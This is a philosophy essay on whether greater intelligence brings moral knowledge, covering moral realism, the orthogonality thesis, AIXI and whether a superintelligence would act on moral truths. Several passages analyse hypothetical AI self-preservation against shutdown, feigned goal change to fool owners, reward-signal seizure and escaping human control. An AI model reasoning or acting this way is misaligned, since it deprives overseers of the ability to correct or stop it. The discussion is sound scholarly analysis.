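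Parfit was not persuaded. In a later volume, he imagined a hypnotist who tosses a coin to decide whether to make someone believe that incest between siblings is wrong. Once we learned that our belief came about this way, he said, we could not justifiably assume it was true. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell agrees that we would have to look for reasons to keep the belief, but says we should have done that anyway. He also imagines lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact copy of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. The copy is lucky to have such a good brain, but his proofs are as good as Euler's. In the same way, we may be lucky to have minds that get morality roughly right, but that luck would not make them unreliable.

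This is a reasonable defence of human moral knowledge, but it undermines the simple argument. Chappell accepts that beings who think pain is good could defend their view in the same way, and that no neutral test would show which side is right. On his account, moral knowledge requires the right starting point, so a modest mind that has it can know that torture is wrong even though a brilliant mind without it may never find out.

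Other realists have tried to show that Street's argument adds nothing new. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the realist has a good answer whether a certain claim about value is true or false. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that our moral attitudes evolved to track moral facts. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common reply is that if her argument works, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe should depend on our attitudes. The two cases differ, though, because an ancestor with poor standards for judging whether a lion was nearby would sometimes have been eaten, and nothing comparable happened to an ancestor who was wrong about the moral importance of strangers.

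### Recognising wrongness

Williamson thinks philosophers have made moral knowledge seem stranger than it is. He argues that people can recognise that an act was wrong in much the same way as they recognise that a kick was deliberate or a remark was rude, normally without deducing it from a principle. If someone poisons a man called Alex, we may be sure that it was wrong but less sure of any general rule that implies it, because most simple rules have exceptions. Poisoning Hitler in 1939, for example, would not have been wrong. To know that an act is wrong, we only need to judge similar cases reliably.

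Williamson also questions the assumption, in the calculation about the man and the foreigners, that moral facts make no difference to what anyone observes. An act's wrongness could help cause people to believe it is wrong, and the man could then treat their moral reactions as evidence. But he would first have to accept that they are good at recognising wrongness, and he is unlikely to accept this about people who object to his treatment of foreigners.

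This account fits the case of the kitchen porter, who recognised cruelty when he saw it. It gives less reason to think that a cleverer person would recognise more. Williamson gives the example of an expert chess player who can see that a position is winning, but chess players learn to see this partly by losing games. Williamson also says that people usually understand acts in their own society better than acts elsewhere, so a brilliant newcomer might start at a disadvantage. Intelligence would probably help more later. Once people can recognise particular wrongs, Williamson says, they can formulate principles, test them against cases and use them to correct biases in their first reactions.

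### Would perfect reasoners agree?

If intelligence leads to moral truth, very intelligent minds that think about morality for long enough should end up agreeing. Parfit thought that realists like him had to defend this claim. If other people could reason perfectly and still reject what seems obvious to us, we would have to believe that only we could see the truth, and Parfit doubted that we could be so special.

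Parfit therefore tried to show that rival moral theories agree more than they seem to. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, describes this as a defence of realism against the argument from disagreement. Parfit considered the best versions of Kant's theory, of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and of contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject. He concluded that their supporters had been climbing the same mountain by different routes. He also thought that they still had far to go, since non-religious ethics was "the youngest and the least advanced" of the sciences, according to the London Review of Books' *On What Matters*. If so, faster thinkers might reach the top sooner. But the American philosopher Susan Wolf, in a comment in the same book, doubted that there was only one mountain. The three theories also come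 from philosophers who had read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people who had never heard of Kant would be.

Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, gave the best-known case against convergence in 1999, and Street has used it since. Gibbard imagines a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, has a vivid imagination and never contradicts himself. He has thought carefully about his values and still approves of torture.

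Philosophers disagree about him, as *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on Street's work, explains. Kantians think he could not exist. Street and other followers of David Hume think he could, and that he might then have a reason to torture people. Realists who think he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values must reject the idea that perfect reasoning leads to moral truth from every starting point.

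If knowing moral truths is part of what we mean by intelligence, it is trivial that more intelligent minds know more of them. Realists could use this definition to say that Caligula is less intelligent than he seems, because he cannot see that torture is wrong, but we would learn nothing from it about a mind that is brilliant only at physics and planning. Smyth makes a similar complaint about realists who call their opponents irrational. If "irrational" just means having the wrong moral beliefs, these realists have restated the disagreement without explaining it.

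The Kantian answer would support the simple argument better. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, because it is what makes their aims worth pursuing for them. Consistency, she argues, then requires them to value everyone else's humanity too. If this is right, Caligula has made a mistake that a clever enough mind could find. But he could reply that he values his own humanity because it is his, and most of the difficulty is in showing why he must then value his victims' humanity as well.

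Being able to describe Caligula does not prove that he is possible. For centuries, people thought they could imagine someone using a ruler and compass to draw a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, but in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that such a drawing is impossible. Caligula's values might also contain a hidden contradiction. But nobody has found one, and the possibility of one is not enough for the simple argument to succeed.

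Parfit thinks it would be more worrying to meet Caligula than to imagine him. Chappell disagrees. If two thermometers give different readings, at least one is faulty, so we learn something from a real disagreement that we would not learn from an imaginary one. But if two people have both reasoned perfectly and differ only in where they started, neither has discovered a fault in the other's reasoning. One reader replied that such a disagreement would show that human beings often start from the wrong place, so any of us might have too. This seems right, and it means that agreement would also be informative. If many minds with very different origins independently came to condemn torture, that would be some evidence for realism. The evidence would be much weaker if they had all been trained on the same books.

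Smyth asks how much moral disagreement would disappear if people knew the relevant facts. He doesn't speculate about perfect reasoners, because we have no way of knowing what they would believe. To illustrate, he assumes that 75 per cent of moral beliefs come from gut feeling and the rest from factual beliefs. If two people disagree, there is then a 56 per cent chance that both are relying on gut feeling, and only a 6 per cent chance that both are relying on factual beliefs. In the remaining 38 per cent of cases, better information might or might not help.

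Smyth's figure of 75 per cent is an assumption based on Haidt's theory, and research on dumbfounding suggests it may be too high. If it were 50 per cent, a quarter of disagreements would be between two people who both relied on facts. That is a lot more, but information alone would probably still leave many disagreements unsettled.

Smyth also doubts that careful reflection frees people from their upbringing. He finds it suspicious that modern philosophers who claim to have examined their values so often end up with the egalitarian views of their own society. Those views may well be true, but a superintelligence that learned its values from us and then endorsed them would give us little independent reason to believe them.

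### If moral truth depends on our values

People who reject moral realism can still think about ethics, though it is harder to say what they are trying to find out. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* compares their inquiry to "map-making with no territory".

On Street and Hopster's view, a more intelligent mind would be better at working out what follows from its own values. They expect humans to agree about a good deal because we share most of our evolutionary history and many of our needs, but they have no such reason to expect agreement from a mind with a different history. A superintelligent Caligula would know better than any human what follows from his own values. He might also be very good at working out what follows from ours, as a non-believer can be an expert on canon law.

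Many people who have never studied philosophy seem to think similarly. Hopster describes experiments in which participants considered two parties who disagreed about a moral question. When both parties came from the participants' own culture, participants mostly thought that one had to be wrong. They were less sure when one party came from a very different culture, and less sure still when it came from another planet.

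Chappell argues that Street's constructivism contradicts itself. Constructivism implies that if he had values like Caligula's, he really ought to torture people. But he now judges that he ought not to torture people even if he came to have those values. If that judgement survives reflection, constructivism makes it true as well. Street accepts that she must therefore show that realism could not survive reflection from anyone's point of view, which is a lot to prove.

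Gibbard, who invented the coherent Caligula, is an expressivist. He thinks, roughly, that judging what one ought to do is a kind of planning. When he says that Caligula ought not to torture people, he is expressing a plan not to torture people even if he were in Caligula's position. He can therefore condemn Caligula without claiming that Caligula has overlooked a fact. He also thinks his theory leaves room for innocent mistakes, a claim Kurth examines in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*.

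On this expressivist view, a more intelligent mind's plans may be better informed and more consistent without being kinder. Calling such a mind morally wiser partly expresses approval of how it forms its attitudes, and an expressivist could withdraw that approval if the mind came to favour torture.

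## Can a mind of any intelligence have any final goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that we can't infer a mind's final goals from its level of intelligence. A mind might therefore be far more intelligent than any human and care about nothing that humans care about. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. An equally intelligent machine might want to cure disease.

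The thesis is about what a mind wants and doesn't limit what it can work out. As Dung stresses, a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering "What ought I to do?" and at writing ethics papers. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would still not want to follow its own advice. So someone can accept the thesis and believe that greater intelligence brings greater moral insight.

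Bostrom writes "more or less" because he allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the thesis is about which minds are logically possible, so it does not imply that a superintelligence with a particular goal would be easy to build.

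### Pain on a future Tuesday

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, or instrumental intelligence. He chose this word instead of "rationality" because some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, but when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

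This man could be an excellent planner. He might book an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday to avoid a slight toothache on Monday. He might foresee that he will try to cancel on Tuesday morning, and pay the dentist in advance to ignore him. Parfit thought his preference was irrational, since nothing about Tuesdays makes pain matter less. Bostrom says only that the man need not be unintelligent, because he predicts and plans as well as anyone, and takes no side on whether the preference is irrational.

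Bostrom treats moral facts in the same way. He allows that any fully rational agent might grasp them and act on them, but argues that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. This defends the thesis but also narrows it. A philosopher who thinks cruelty is contrary to reason can accept everything Bostrom says about intelligence and reply that he has left out the part of reason that matters most in ethics.

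Bostrom thinks the narrow sense is the useful one for predicting what a powerful machine would do. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Orthogonality Thesis* about a machine able to surround a star with solar collectors. Redefining "intelligent" to exclude anything with a foolish goal would not make that machine any less powerful.

The thesis also fits well with the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief never moves an agent to act without some desire. If that theory is right, learning a moral truth would not by itself give a machine a new desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if the theory is false. Some beliefs might motivate on their own, but an agent's desires might be strong enough to override them. An agent might also be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. Or someone might build a powerful system so alien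 that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

### Counting paperclips

Decision theorists have a standard formula for choosing between acts:

expected utility of an act = the sum, over every possible outcome, of (probability of the outcome if the agent does the act × utility of the outcome)

In expected utility theory, the utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. A rational agent weights the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. Greater intelligence can help an agent estimate the probabilities more accurately and find acts that a less intelligent agent would miss. But the calculation includes no test of whether the utilities are good ones, so the agent uses whatever utilities it has.

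Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and runs a factory that could make a billion. It considers whether to replace this goal with a moral one, helping people. If it keeps its present goal, there is a 90 per cent chance that it makes the billion and a 10 per cent chance that its owners shut it down before it makes any. If it adopts the moral goal, it will make the 50 million paperclips that people need and spend the rest of its time running clinics, which will help two million people. (All these numbers are invented.)

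| Choice | Expected paperclips | Expected number of people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 900 million | 0 |
| Adopt the moral goal | 50 million | 2 million |

The AI has not changed its goal yet, so it compares the two choices by counting paperclips, and it keeps its current goal. An AI that had exactly the same beliefs but counted people helped would choose the second row. Greater intelligence might correct the 90 per cent or the 50 million, or find a third option, but it would not show the AI whether to count paperclips or people helped.

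Yudkowsky compares this with offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he would expect more people to die if he took it, and he objects to that now. The argument applies to good goals as well as bad ones, so a kind superintelligence would have the same reason to stay kind.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a paperclip maker need not have any opinions about value. It could choose what to do by answering only factual questions, such as how many paperclips each act would produce. Gibbard's coherent Caligula, by contrast, does have a view about what is good. A machine with no such view does not disagree with anyone about value, so its behaviour would not show that human life is worthless or that morality is relative.

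### Armstrong's argument from an ideal agent

The paperclip example shows how such an agent would reason if it existed, but not that it could exist. Armstrong tries to show that it could. He admits that Bostrom's thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. He sets these aside, along with goals so complicated that the agent could not function, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He considers only intelligent agents, since any agent can be made stupider. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

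His main theoretical example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, with each extra binary digit halving the weight. As it acts and observes, it rules out the worlds that do not fit its observations. At each step it picks the action with the highest total reward, averaged by weight over the remaining worlds. It would work in the same way whether we rewarded it for making paperclips or for curing malaria.

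AIXI is the best agent in theory, as Armstrong calls it, only in a limited sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent gets more expected reward when we average over all computable worlds with AIXI's weights, although another agent may do better in a particular world. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter also showed that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every world and better in at least one. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every agent has this property if we consider all computable worlds, so it doesn't set AIXI apart. They also found that AIXI can behave very badly if we measure program length in a badly chosen programming language.

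These results damage the claim that AIXI is the best agent more than they damage Armstrong's argument. An unlucky choice of language gives AIXI bad expectations about the world, which would hurt it whether its goal was making paperclips or curing malaria. Yudkowsky points out a limitation that affects the argument more directly: a version of AIXI with limited computing power can care only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal. It would want the signal that normally follows paperclips, and might be just as willing to seize control of that signal as to make paperclips. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly removes this limitation by extending AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function. It proves that a best way of acting exists for each function, though these functions still range over what the agent does and observes.

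No computer could run AIXI itself, so Armstrong needs a further step to reach agents that could exist. He imagines giving an AIXI-like being the job of designing an ordinary AI that would pursue the being's goal in our world. If it succeeded, the AI it designed would be the agent he is looking for. But even an unlimited designer cannot make something impossible, so the story doesn't prove that it would succeed. Armstrong uses it mainly to show how much someone has to believe in order to deny the thesis. If paperclips are a goal that no highly intelligent agent could have, then:

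1. no efficient program that could run in the real world could have the goal of making paperclips;
2. a being with unlimited time and intelligence that wanted paperclips would fail to design one;
3. a human society that badly wanted to design one would fail too, even with a million years and huge resources;
4. a rich human society that badly wanted paperclips could not itself pursue them efficiently;
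5. nor could any society of aliens;
6. no course of rewards could train a highly intelligent agent to pursue paperclips;
7. no process of evolution could produce such an agent.

As Armstrong says, the last six claims follow from the first, so they show how strong it is but aren't separate arguments for it. He thinks the fourth goes against everything we know about human nature. People have devoted enormous effort to odd projects, such as pyramids. A critic could reply that the workers wanted food or feared punishment, and moved stones only as a means to those ends. Armstrong's answer is to combine the enforcer and the worker in one machine. One part would switch off the other if it didn't make paperclips, and the other part is intelligent and has staying on as its main goal. Paperclips are only a means for the second part, but the machine as a whole would pursue them intelligently.

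His best argument uses an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect an oracle to a less intelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one predicted to produce the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. To reject this argument, a critic has to say that any mind good enough at prediction would come to care about how others use its predictions, and would mislead those with bad aims. That could be true of some minds, but it is hard to see why it must be true of all of them.

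Armstrong describes two ways the thesis might fail for machines that people actually build. All superintelligences might end up with one of a few goals, or there might be some large classes of goals that none of them could have. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because it would have to happen even when designers foresaw it and did their best to prevent it. He admits that his arguments against the second are weaker, and he does not claim to have proved the thesis for the machines we could build.

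### Could a general intelligence question its goals?

AIXI does not evaluate whether its rewards are worth having, but people do evaluate their own goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, therefore accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt it for general intelligence. They think that people who warn about superintelligence mean general intelligence when they say it could escape human control, but only instrumental intelligence when they say it could have any goal.

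Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for a good way to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which problem matters and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They imagine an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. To be dangerous, it must be able to look beyond the board and see, for example, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why a mind that can think of these things could not also think that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second.

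They consider four reasons a superintelligence might keep a bizarre goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect but never change its mind, or change its mind but not act accordingly. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and might sometimes do so, but he thinks this would rarely lead it to change them. To decide whether one goal is better than another, the AI needs a standard of comparison, and its only standard is its present goal. The general's case supports his view, since she gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war.

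Häggström also denies that the line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary. A superintelligence could consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it might not agree that it is. Intelligence also helps a mind reject falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better, all else being equal, is false, and the AI would be right to reject it. If "better" means something else, such as "causes less suffering", the AI may agree that the claim is true and still want only to win at Go.

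This reply leaves out the possibility that "better" refers to a moral truth that does not depend on anyone's goals. Häggström acknowledges that his argument would fail if there were such truths and any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover them and act on them. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that its real goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He notes that this answer is circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

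Dung replies to Müller and Cannon along similar lines. He says that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals but might have no motive to change them. He then has to explain why people do change theirs. One of his suggestions is that our final goals are really basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers still want food but have decided that something else matters more. His better suggestion is that in many AI systems, a process separate from the system's own reasoning sets the goals, which may not be true of people.

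Müller and Cannon's objection works best for minds like ours. Few people have a single final goal, and most of us are not sure what we ultimately want. Someone who has always wanted to be a good father and a successful barrister may realise at forty that he cannot be both, and thinking about it may change what he wants. They mention the philosopher Olav Vassend, who points out that the mathematics of decision theory allows an agent to revise its utilities instead of its probabilities. A superintelligence with many vague and conflicting goals might therefore change its goals a good deal as it reflected, for better or worse. But the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligent minds with more or less any goal are possible, not that every intelligent mind would keep its goals. Müller and Cannon do not show that an intelligent mind with one clear goal is impossible.

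### Learning about the world and learning to care

Even if such minds are possible, they might be hard to produce. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that learning to respond to evidence and to ethical features may have a common root. Babies learn early to work out what other people want, notice and believe, because adults are the most important part of their surroundings. To predict other people well, a child has to represent how things look to them instead of assuming they are just like her. She also learns whom she can trust. Railton thinks the same general abilities help her see when someone needs help or is being treated badly.

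If this is right, a developer could not simply add ethics to a finished intelligence or remove it, and removing it might damage other abilities. Railton finds some support for this in research on psychopaths. Many of them have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing what will go wrong, even for themselves. This makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans, contrary to their popular image as cool and brilliant.

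That evidence is only suggestive, since the same brain abnormality could cause both problems even if neither depends on the other. Railton himself mentions manipulative people who do well on standard measures of intelligence and can prosper for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from being able to build one. Self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each car used its own to get ahead of the rest. He hopes that a superintelligence would see that people are more useful as partners than as servants.

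But this gives a superintelligence reason to cooperate only while cooperation serves its goals. A paperclip maker could share its data honestly for years because that was the quickest way to learn, and stop once it had nothing left to learn from us. Railton's idea goes further, since a child who learns by cooperating normally comes to care about the people she cooperates with. Whether a machine would do the same is an empirical question, and nobody has yet shown that caring about others is necessary for predicting them well. Dung notes that Railton does not say a superintelligence without ethics would be impossible to build. Railton's suggestion is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, but if it is correct, paperclip makers may be much rarer than the thesis might suggest.

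### When an agent has reason to change its own goal

An agent can sometimes serve its present goal by giving it up. In the paperclip example, the AI had a 90 per cent chance of running its factory if it kept its goal. But suppose its owners can read its code and will almost certainly shut down any AI that wants only paperclips. If the chance of surviving with its old goal is below 5 per cent, keeping that goal will produce fewer than 50 million paperclips on average, and the AI will make more by adopting the moral goal.

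Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, work out when an AGI can change its own final goal. In most cases, it must expect the change to serve its old goal, and it must care how others will treat it. Others must also be able to see, at least partly, what it wants, because otherwise it could just pretend to have changed.

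Promises give it a common reason to change. Suppose Alice can help the AI make 100 extra paperclips, and it offers her a reward that would cost it 20. Once she has helped, paying her would only lose it 20 paperclips, so it would not pay. Alice can see this coming and does not help. But the AI could visibly alter itself so that it hated breaking promises more than it hated losing 20 paperclips. Alice would then trust it, and it would end up 80 paperclips ahead. (A good reputation can sometimes do the same job, but not if the AI could gain enough by cheating once.)

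Threats can make an AI change its final goal too. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maker's code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maker obeys because that will result in more paperclips.

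A more intelligent agent would be better at spotting such opportunities, so its goals could depend on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version says that more or less any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment, and their cases are evidence against it. The weak version says only that each combination is possible in some environment, and their cases are consistent with it. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals, while one with a few strong rivals would probably change them somewhat. If many equally powerful AIs were fighting for survival, they might all end up with nearly the same goals.

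These shared goals would not have to be moral ones. An AI might make itself vengeful to frighten its rivals, or make itself suffer enormously if it gave in to blackmail. It would also have little strategic reason to care about infants or animals, which can neither threaten it nor offer it much. Still, a goal adopted for selfish reasons would be a real goal. In a story Miller and colleagues tell, a weak AI comes to care about people so that they will not turn it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to, because it cares about them.

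### What is possible and what is likely

People of almost any height can have almost any weight, but tall people still usually weigh more than short people. Similarly, intelligence and good goals could be strongly correlated even if every combination of the two were possible. The fact that a superintelligence could have terrible goals therefore doesn't imply that it probably will, or that its intelligence is no evidence of what its goals are. Critics complain that people who use the orthogonality thesis often draw one of these conclusions from it.

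There are also intermediate possibilities. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI revises it. If the thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If every intelligent mind discovers the moral truth and acts on it, the point can come to rest in only one place. But there might be a few dozen resting places, some good and some dreadful, and which one an AI reached would depend on the goal its designers first gave it.

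How people build a machine will affect which goals it is likely to have. Most developers want their machines to be helpful, and a company has little to gain from one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. But he thinks it would be easier to build an AI with the goal of calculating the digits of pi than one with anything like human values, because simple goals are easier to specify.

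Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that real-world intelligence cannot be separated from values. Living things evolved internal guides that help them avoid fatal mistakes. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. These guides also direct the animal's attention, and Heylighen thinks no intelligence could manage without something similar. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that had to list every possible plan before working out how many paperclips each would produce could never finish.

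Heylighen thinks language models avoid this problem because they learn which next step is plausible from human writing, which is full of human values. He imagines asking a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. He says it would suggest machinery and materials, and that there is no chance it would propose using human flesh, even if it knew how, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to such systems.

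Heylighen is right that any workable mind needs guides to what matters, and that the decision theorist's formula leaves them out. But his argument doesn't show that these guides must be moral. Chess programs beat every human player without examining all 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. They have learned which positions are promising, meaning only that they are likely to lead to a win. A paperclip maker could learn in the same way which plans were likely to lead to paperclips, and its plans would only need to be better than ours, not the best possible.

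His view of language models is more plausible as a claim about how they usually behave than about what they could become. A system that learns from human writing will pick up many human values, though how well it applies them has to be tested. But prediction is only the first stage of training. As Dung points out, developers also train commercial language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding some outputs so that the system produces more of them.

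Dung thinks this kind of training gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. The designer chooses the reward, and a system can become excellent at obtaining more or less any reward if it comes often enough to learn from. Some systems in video games have become skilful at something useless, going round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as their designers intended. He accepts that this evidence comes mostly from limited tasks. Nobody yet knows whether every reward could teach a system to handle the whole range of real-world problems, or only some could.

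Intelligence and goals could be connected in practice without the connection favouring morality. Yudkowsky reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that perhaps only some goals can remain stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, because trainers can properly check only whether it is getting the right signals from its senses. Christiano gives this some weight but does not think it the most likely outcome. If it happened, concern for other people might be one of the goals that did not last.

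## Would a mind that knew the moral truth act on it?

Socrates thought that nobody who knows what is right does what is wrong. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he argues that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil" (translation on Perseids, a digital library of classical texts). If he was right, a superintelligence that understood morality would have no bad goals.

Socrates thinks people misdescribe what happened when they say that they knew what was best but pleasure overcame them. He gets his listeners to agree that the good is the same as the pleasant. A man who drinks all evening, although the hangover will hurt more than the drinking pleases him, has then accepted a large harm in return for a small good. Socrates says nobody would do that if he saw their sizes correctly. The hangover seemed smaller than it was because it was far off, just as distant objects look smaller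 than they are. The man needed skill in measuring pleasures and pains, which is a kind of knowledge and presumably one that intelligence improves.

This explains why some people drink too much. But a person can also say, while drinking, that he is making a mistake, and correctly predict how bad he will feel. Aristotle compared such people to drunks who recite the verses of Empedocles. They can say the words, but at that moment the words mean little to them.

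A bigger difficulty is that Socrates' argument concerns what is good for the person who acts. A thief who measures accurately might find that stealing will bring him more pleasure than pain. Socrates and his listeners would reject the example because they have already agreed that honourable acts are good and useful, but someone who doubts that needs another argument. By similar reasoning, a machine that wanted only paperclips would never knowingly choose the act that made fewer of them. Bostrom would agree, and this conclusion gives the machine no reason to be moral.

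### From moral facts to moral behaviour

The modern argument does not assume that doing right is pleasant or useful:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would know them.
3. Whoever judges an act to be their duty is motivated to do it.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent mind would act morally.

Häggström calls a version of the three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His third condition is stronger because it requires that knowing the moral truth compels an intelligent agent to act on it. He doubts that all three hold, and remarks on how benign a universe would be if its laws guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would work against evil. But he thinks we should give some probability above zero to all three being true.

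The probability that a superintelligence would act on moral facts falls quickly as the conditions add up. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 65 per cent sure that there are moral facts, 80 per cent sure that a superintelligence would know them if there are, and 40 per cent sure that it would then act on them. The probability of all three is about 21 per cent. A superintelligence might still behave well for other reasons, for instance because its designers gave it good goals.

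The forum essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* presents an argument in which each step is probabilistic. Its author argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing an act is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. The author concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. This argument is more cautious than the numbered one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's title states, because a superintelligence with terrible goals could be unlikely but still possible. The author accepts that the argument does not refute Yudkowsky's weak version of the thesis, on which at least one possible design is a paperclip maker.

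One reader of the essay noticed two gaps between knowing the moral truth and acting on it. A machine might believe that some objectively privileged system of rules forbids lying without itself judging that lying is wrong. It might also judge that lying is wrong and lie anyway.

Even if the argument works, the result might be bad for human beings. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if morality required maximizing pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then rearrange matter into whatever form yields the most pleasure per kilogram, which is not the human brain. Bostrom suggested giving up almost all of the accessible universe to this project and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. People could make that compromise only if they still controlled the machine's goals, because a mind that always did what it judged best would presumably convert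 the Milky Way too.

### How many philosophers accept the premises?

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers about moral facts and moral motivation. Dung reports the answers of metaethicists, who study what morality is and how we could know about it. The figures for all respondents come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

| Accept or lean towards | Metaethicists | All respondents |
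|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 62.07% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% | 26.12% |
| Motivational internalism | 41.18% | 41.01% |
| Motivational externalism | 44.80% | 39.33% |

The argument needs both realism and internalism, and many philosophers accept only one. If the percentages for metaethicists describe the same people, the share who accept both must be between about 7 and 41 per cent. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 27 per cent. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share below about 27 per cent.

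Moral realism fits well with externalism. Realists think moral facts, like geological facts, exist whatever anyone wants, and we wouldn't expect someone to gain a new desire just by learning geology. Internalism fits more easily with expressivism, which treats a moral judgement as an attitude.

Support for internalism at comparable departments also fell from about 35 to 30 per cent between 2009 and 2020, while support for externalism rose from about 30 to 33 per cent, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*. These figures don't settle which view is true, but experts are too divided for anyone to establish the third premise by appealing to what they believe.

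### Hume's objection

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A man can use reason to work out that the last train leaves at ten, but he will hurry to the station only if he wants to get home. Hume called reason the slave of the passions, and said it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

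Modern defenders of Hume often explain his view with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should correct the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's, the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list because we revise them to fit the world, while desires are like the shopper's because we try to change the world to fit them. On this view, the belief that stealing is wrong only describes stealing, and a person also needs a desire not to do wrong in order to act on it.

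Hume's theory seems to conflict with two other plausible claims, that moral judgements are beliefs and that they necessarily motivate. Most philosophers who see a conflict give up one of the three claims. In *Metaethics*, Finlay (2012) says that externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate, and that other philosophers reject Hume's theory.

| Claim that philosophers give up | Who gives it up | Effect on the argument |
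|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements are beliefs | Expressivists | There are no moral facts for a superintelligence to discover |
| Moral judgements necessarily motivate | Externalists | A superintelligence might know its duty and be indifferent |
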